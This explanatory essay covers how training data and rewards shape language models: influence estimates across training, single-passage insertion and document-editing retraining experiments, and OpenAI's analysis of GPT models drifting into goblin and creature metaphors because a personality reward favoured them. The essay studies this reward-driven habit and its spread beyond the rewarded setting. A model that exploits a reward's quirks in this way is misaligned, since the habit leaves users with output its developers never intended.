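An example's influence can fade because later updates replace it. With AdamW's weight decay at Bilibili's peak settings, less than 1% of an update would remain after 100,000 steps. An update can also become less useful as the rest of the model changes. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* measured the combined effect by testing finished models on their own training batches, in the order the models had seen them. The latest batches did not always have the lowest loss. In experiments that placed 5 billion tokens of code-rich text at different points in the run, the text helped most where this loss was lowest.

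Influence can also change because the model is learning something different. To track influence through a training run, Lee and colleagues used a measure from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) that doesn't require training to have settled at a minimum of the loss. Starting from a checkpoint, the software makes many small, partly random changes to the parameters and records the loss on each example. Training on one example should lower the loss on another if their losses tend to rise and fall together, and raise it if they tend to move in opposite directions.

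Suppose the model is moving from an old solution to a new one, and p is the probability that it has reached the new one. The covariance between the two examples' losses then includes an extra term:

p(1 − p) × (change in loss on example 1) × (change in loss on example 2)

where each change is the difference between the two solutions. If the new solution lowers one loss by 2 and the other by 1, this term is 0.5 when p is one half, 0.18 when p is 0.9, and zero once the move is complete. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative, so the influence can briefly change sign.

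A peak in influence can therefore help find the examples most affected by a sudden change. But the peak would appear whatever caused the change, so it doesn't show that those examples caused it. The theory also describes an idealised form of learning, and Lee and colleagues say its connection to ordinary training is still the main theoretical gap.

The first test of these predictions used a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first, training on the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the same example made the sparrow harder to learn.

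Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it hurt learning about the cat most at around pass 3,000 and helped most at around pass 6,000, as the estimates predicted. The agreement looks a little better than it should because they presented the estimator settings that best matched the retraining results. Removing one of eight examples is also a much bigger change than removing one document from billions.

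In the smallest Pythia model, the estimates suggested that opening and closing brackets helped each other early in training and then began to interfere. For a direct test in a language model, Lee and colleagues trained a network with 3 million parameters and multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four for 500 steps at a time. In the ordinary run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or kept them from forming reliably.

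These runs started from the same parameters and used the same data order, so the extra weight very probably caused the differences. The sensitive period might come at a different time with another seed. The text in the ordinary run contained repeated patterns throughout, so an investigator who searched for unusual text around step 7,000 would probably have found nothing, even though such patterns affected when the skill appeared.

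A team can also change an example's content instead of its weight. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) rewrote examples that an estimator had scored as harmful to a target behaviour, and the examples' estimated influence changed sign. An example with a harmful score may therefore need editing rather than removal. The comparison used the original checkpoint, though, so it doesn't show what retraining on the rewritten examples would do.

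### Inserting one passage

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single example by training 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For each of eight seeds, they trained one model normally and three with one alteration. In the altered runs, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a text containing a 194-token passage. The passage was about a real person, about an invented person, or made of random characters. The four models for each seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step. This gives 24 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, although the pairs share eight unaltered models.

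Speck and Shepard isolated what a passage had taught by comparing models that had seen it with models that had seen the other readable passage. After 50 steps, having seen the passage lowered the loss on it by 0.039 per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. This made each token about 4% more probable, and the effect had the same direction with all eight seeds. At the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009, neither statistically significant.

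The evidence that the effect faded is stronger for the invented person than for the real one. For the invented person, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final effect of 0.025, so it would probably have found the original effect of 0.039 if that had lasted. For the real person, the final effect had to be 0.079 to have the same chance of detection, which is well above the original effect. The general pattern agrees with the fading that Lesci and colleagues estimated in Pythia.

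While the models were forgetting the passage, their parameters moved further from those of the unaltered models. The distance grew from about 1.4 at step 249 to 220 by the middle of training. By the end it was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds, and it was almost the same for all three passages, including the random characters. A large difference in parameters between two branches is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything in particular from the altered text.

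The models' behaviour differed much less. When Speck and Shepard blended the parameters of an altered model and its unaltered counterpart in varying proportions, the loss rose by at most 0.15 on average, compared with 4.9 for models with different seeds.

Comparing the altered models only with the unaltered ones could make general drift look like memory of a passage, because any small disturbance grows during training. By the end of training, the altered models differed from the unaltered ones by 0.052 on a passage they had never been trained on, which was more than the initial effect of training on either passage. To measure what a model learned from a document, a team also needs to train a branch with a different document in its place.

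Speck and Shepard added the passage measurements after seeing their main results, and tested only one model size and one insertion step. They didn't calculate influence estimates for the same models, so the experiment can't show how accurate those estimates would have been. They cite earlier work by Juhan Bae and colleagues, which found that influence functions poorly approximate retraining without an example.

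### Editing documents and retraining

A skill usually depends on many documents. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of groups of documents on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They chose questions that a model started answering correctly at a particular checkpoint and kept answering correctly. They then replaced related documents in the training text just before that checkpoint with unrelated ones, and trained again from the previous checkpoint with its saved optimizer state. Each new run lasted 150 or 500 steps.

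For simple facts, such as the capital of France, replacing every document that mentioned both names ("France" and "Paris") changed at most 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed the learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the edits had not simply damaged the model.

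For exam questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used a keyword search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. These are the average accuracies over three repeats:

| Model and exam | Original text | Relevant documents replaced | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | −13.8 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | −18.5 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | −41.5 |
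| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | −38.0 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | −12.7 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | −30.0 |

The accuracies are high because they cover only questions the model had just learned. Always giving the most common answer would score 25% to 28%, so the replaced documents contributed to the learning but don't account for all of it. Removing documents found by a search based on similarity of meaning had smaller effects, between 4 and 30 points.

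The column for the original text shows why the repeats were necessary. Nadkarni and colleagues selected only questions that the original run had answered correctly. When they trained again on the same text from the same checkpoint, accuracy on those questions was only 78% to 90%. They attribute the variation between repeats to spreading the calculations over many processors. Some of the original correct answers must have been lucky, so this is another case of regression to the mean. Comparing the edited branches with the original run would have made the edits appear to lower accuracy by an extra 10 to 22 percentage points.

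These experiments show that the documents affected whether the model knew the answers by a certain checkpoint. Explaining why it learned them then, and not earlier, takes more evidence. If similar documents had appeared at a steady rate since the start of training, removing the latest ones might delay the learning by a few hundred steps without explaining why it happened when it did. Training both branches for longer would show whether the one with edited data caught up.

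Nadkarni and colleagues came closer to testing the timing by moving documents that mentioned both names in a fact earlier in training, from the next stretch of text into the current one. The model then answered more of the facts, though not all, correctly one checkpoint early. When those documents appear therefore explains part of the timing. The rest could depend on other documents or on what the model had already learned.

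### Creature metaphors in OpenAI's models

Rewards can also change a model's habits. OpenAI's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) traces this habit to post-training, particularly to a reward for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could select.

The first clear sign came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning creatures asked the team checking for verbal habits to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Because the rise was measured in real traffic, the staff had probably not been misled by a few memorable answers. The measurement doesn't identify a cause, because a new model differs from the old one in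 many ways and users may also have changed what they asked about.

After GPT-5.4 increased the habit further, OpenAI looked at which responses contained the word. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This rules out a general trend towards using the word as the main explanation, since that should have affected the other personalities too. But the personality's instructions asked for playful language and a sense of the world's strangeness, which might have led the model to mention goblins without any special reward. People who chose the personality may also have talked about fantasy more often.

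OpenAI then compared the rewards for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for outputs on the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Because each comparison was within the same task, a preference for tasks about fantasy can't explain this result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words, though, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again would test whether the word itself affects the reward.

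OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits the reported percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to lean either way, at least 16 out of 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time. The result is therefore unlikely to be chance if the datasets were reasonably independent, but the reported percentage doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured the words.

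The training process could plausibly explain the growth, since even a modest preference in the reward can build up over many updates. OpenAI also reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Some of those outputs mentioned creatures, so the habit could pass from one stage of training to another. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspicious numbers of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most references to frogs were legitimate.

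### Did the habit spread beyond the personality?

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but a third of the mentions came from responses without them. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the mentions appeared in both kinds of response during training, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate had risen from 1% to 4% of responses with the instructions, it might have risen from 0.05% to 0.2% of those without.

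This shows that the growth was not confined to the rewarded setting. OpenAI reasonably concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training, but another reward for lively writing, or fine-tuning data that already mentioned creatures, could have raised both rates together. Responses without the instructions come from the same model, so they are not an untreated control.

OpenAI does not report a retraining test. Such a test would train two branches from a checkpoint before the personality training, one with the original Nerdy reward and one with a version that has no preference for creature words. If creature mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose only in the first branch, the reward would be the cause. Repeating the pair from neighbouring checkpoints would guard against mode-hopping like OLMo 3's.

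An outside experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to use the word "goblin" under one of 15 sets of instructions. The habit spread widely after training under "You are a helpful assistant", but after training under some of the others it appeared mostly when the model was given those same instructions. Across four behaviours, including goblins and flattery, habits tended to spread further when the training instructions put the model in an internal state close to its default. The correlation between distance from the default state and how confined the habit was to the training instructions was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger.

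Zhao and colleagues measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training instructions minus its average rate under other instructions. Training in two stages, with default instructions first, cut the narrowness of the goblin habit from 63.5 points to 4.8. But both stages trained the model to say "goblin", so the first could have established the habit under all instructions before the second began.

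A cleaner experiment first used ordinary web text to train the model to respond to a playful set of instructions as it would by default. After goblin training under those instructions, the goblin habit spread a little further, with narrowness falling from 61.9 to 51.3. For flattery, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6. A model's earlier training can therefore affect how far a new habit spreads.

These goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning and much smaller models than OpenAI's. They make OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but can't show how much of the habit in GPT-5.4 came from the Nerdy reward.

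Sampling a few answers from a finished model is much weaker evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from just before OpenAI's explanation, describes about an hour of trying to elicit goblins from five GPT models. Goblins rarely appeared, and the post treats this as evidence against a cause in reward training. But each test used only ten answers per model. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. Several tests also asked for a single word, so the models could not use goblins in a metaphor.

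### Gradual growth and changes with a date

OpenAI contrasts the goblins, which increased over several releases, with faults that make a test score collapse or a training metric spike and so point to one change. A break test on the daily counts would probably pick out the release dates, because each release put a new model in front of users all at once. But the reward had acted earlier, during training, and each release combined its effects with those of everything else that had changed since the previous model. OpenAI made progress by asking where the habit was concentrated and which reward favoured it.

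OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If the affected users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total goblin mentions in ChatGPT would have fallen by about two thirds. Such a fall would show that the personality's instructions were triggering the mentions, but not why the model responded to them that way.

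GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI identified the reward. OpenAI has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If the habit disappears from later models, OpenAI won't know how much each measure contributed unless it also trains a model with only one of them.
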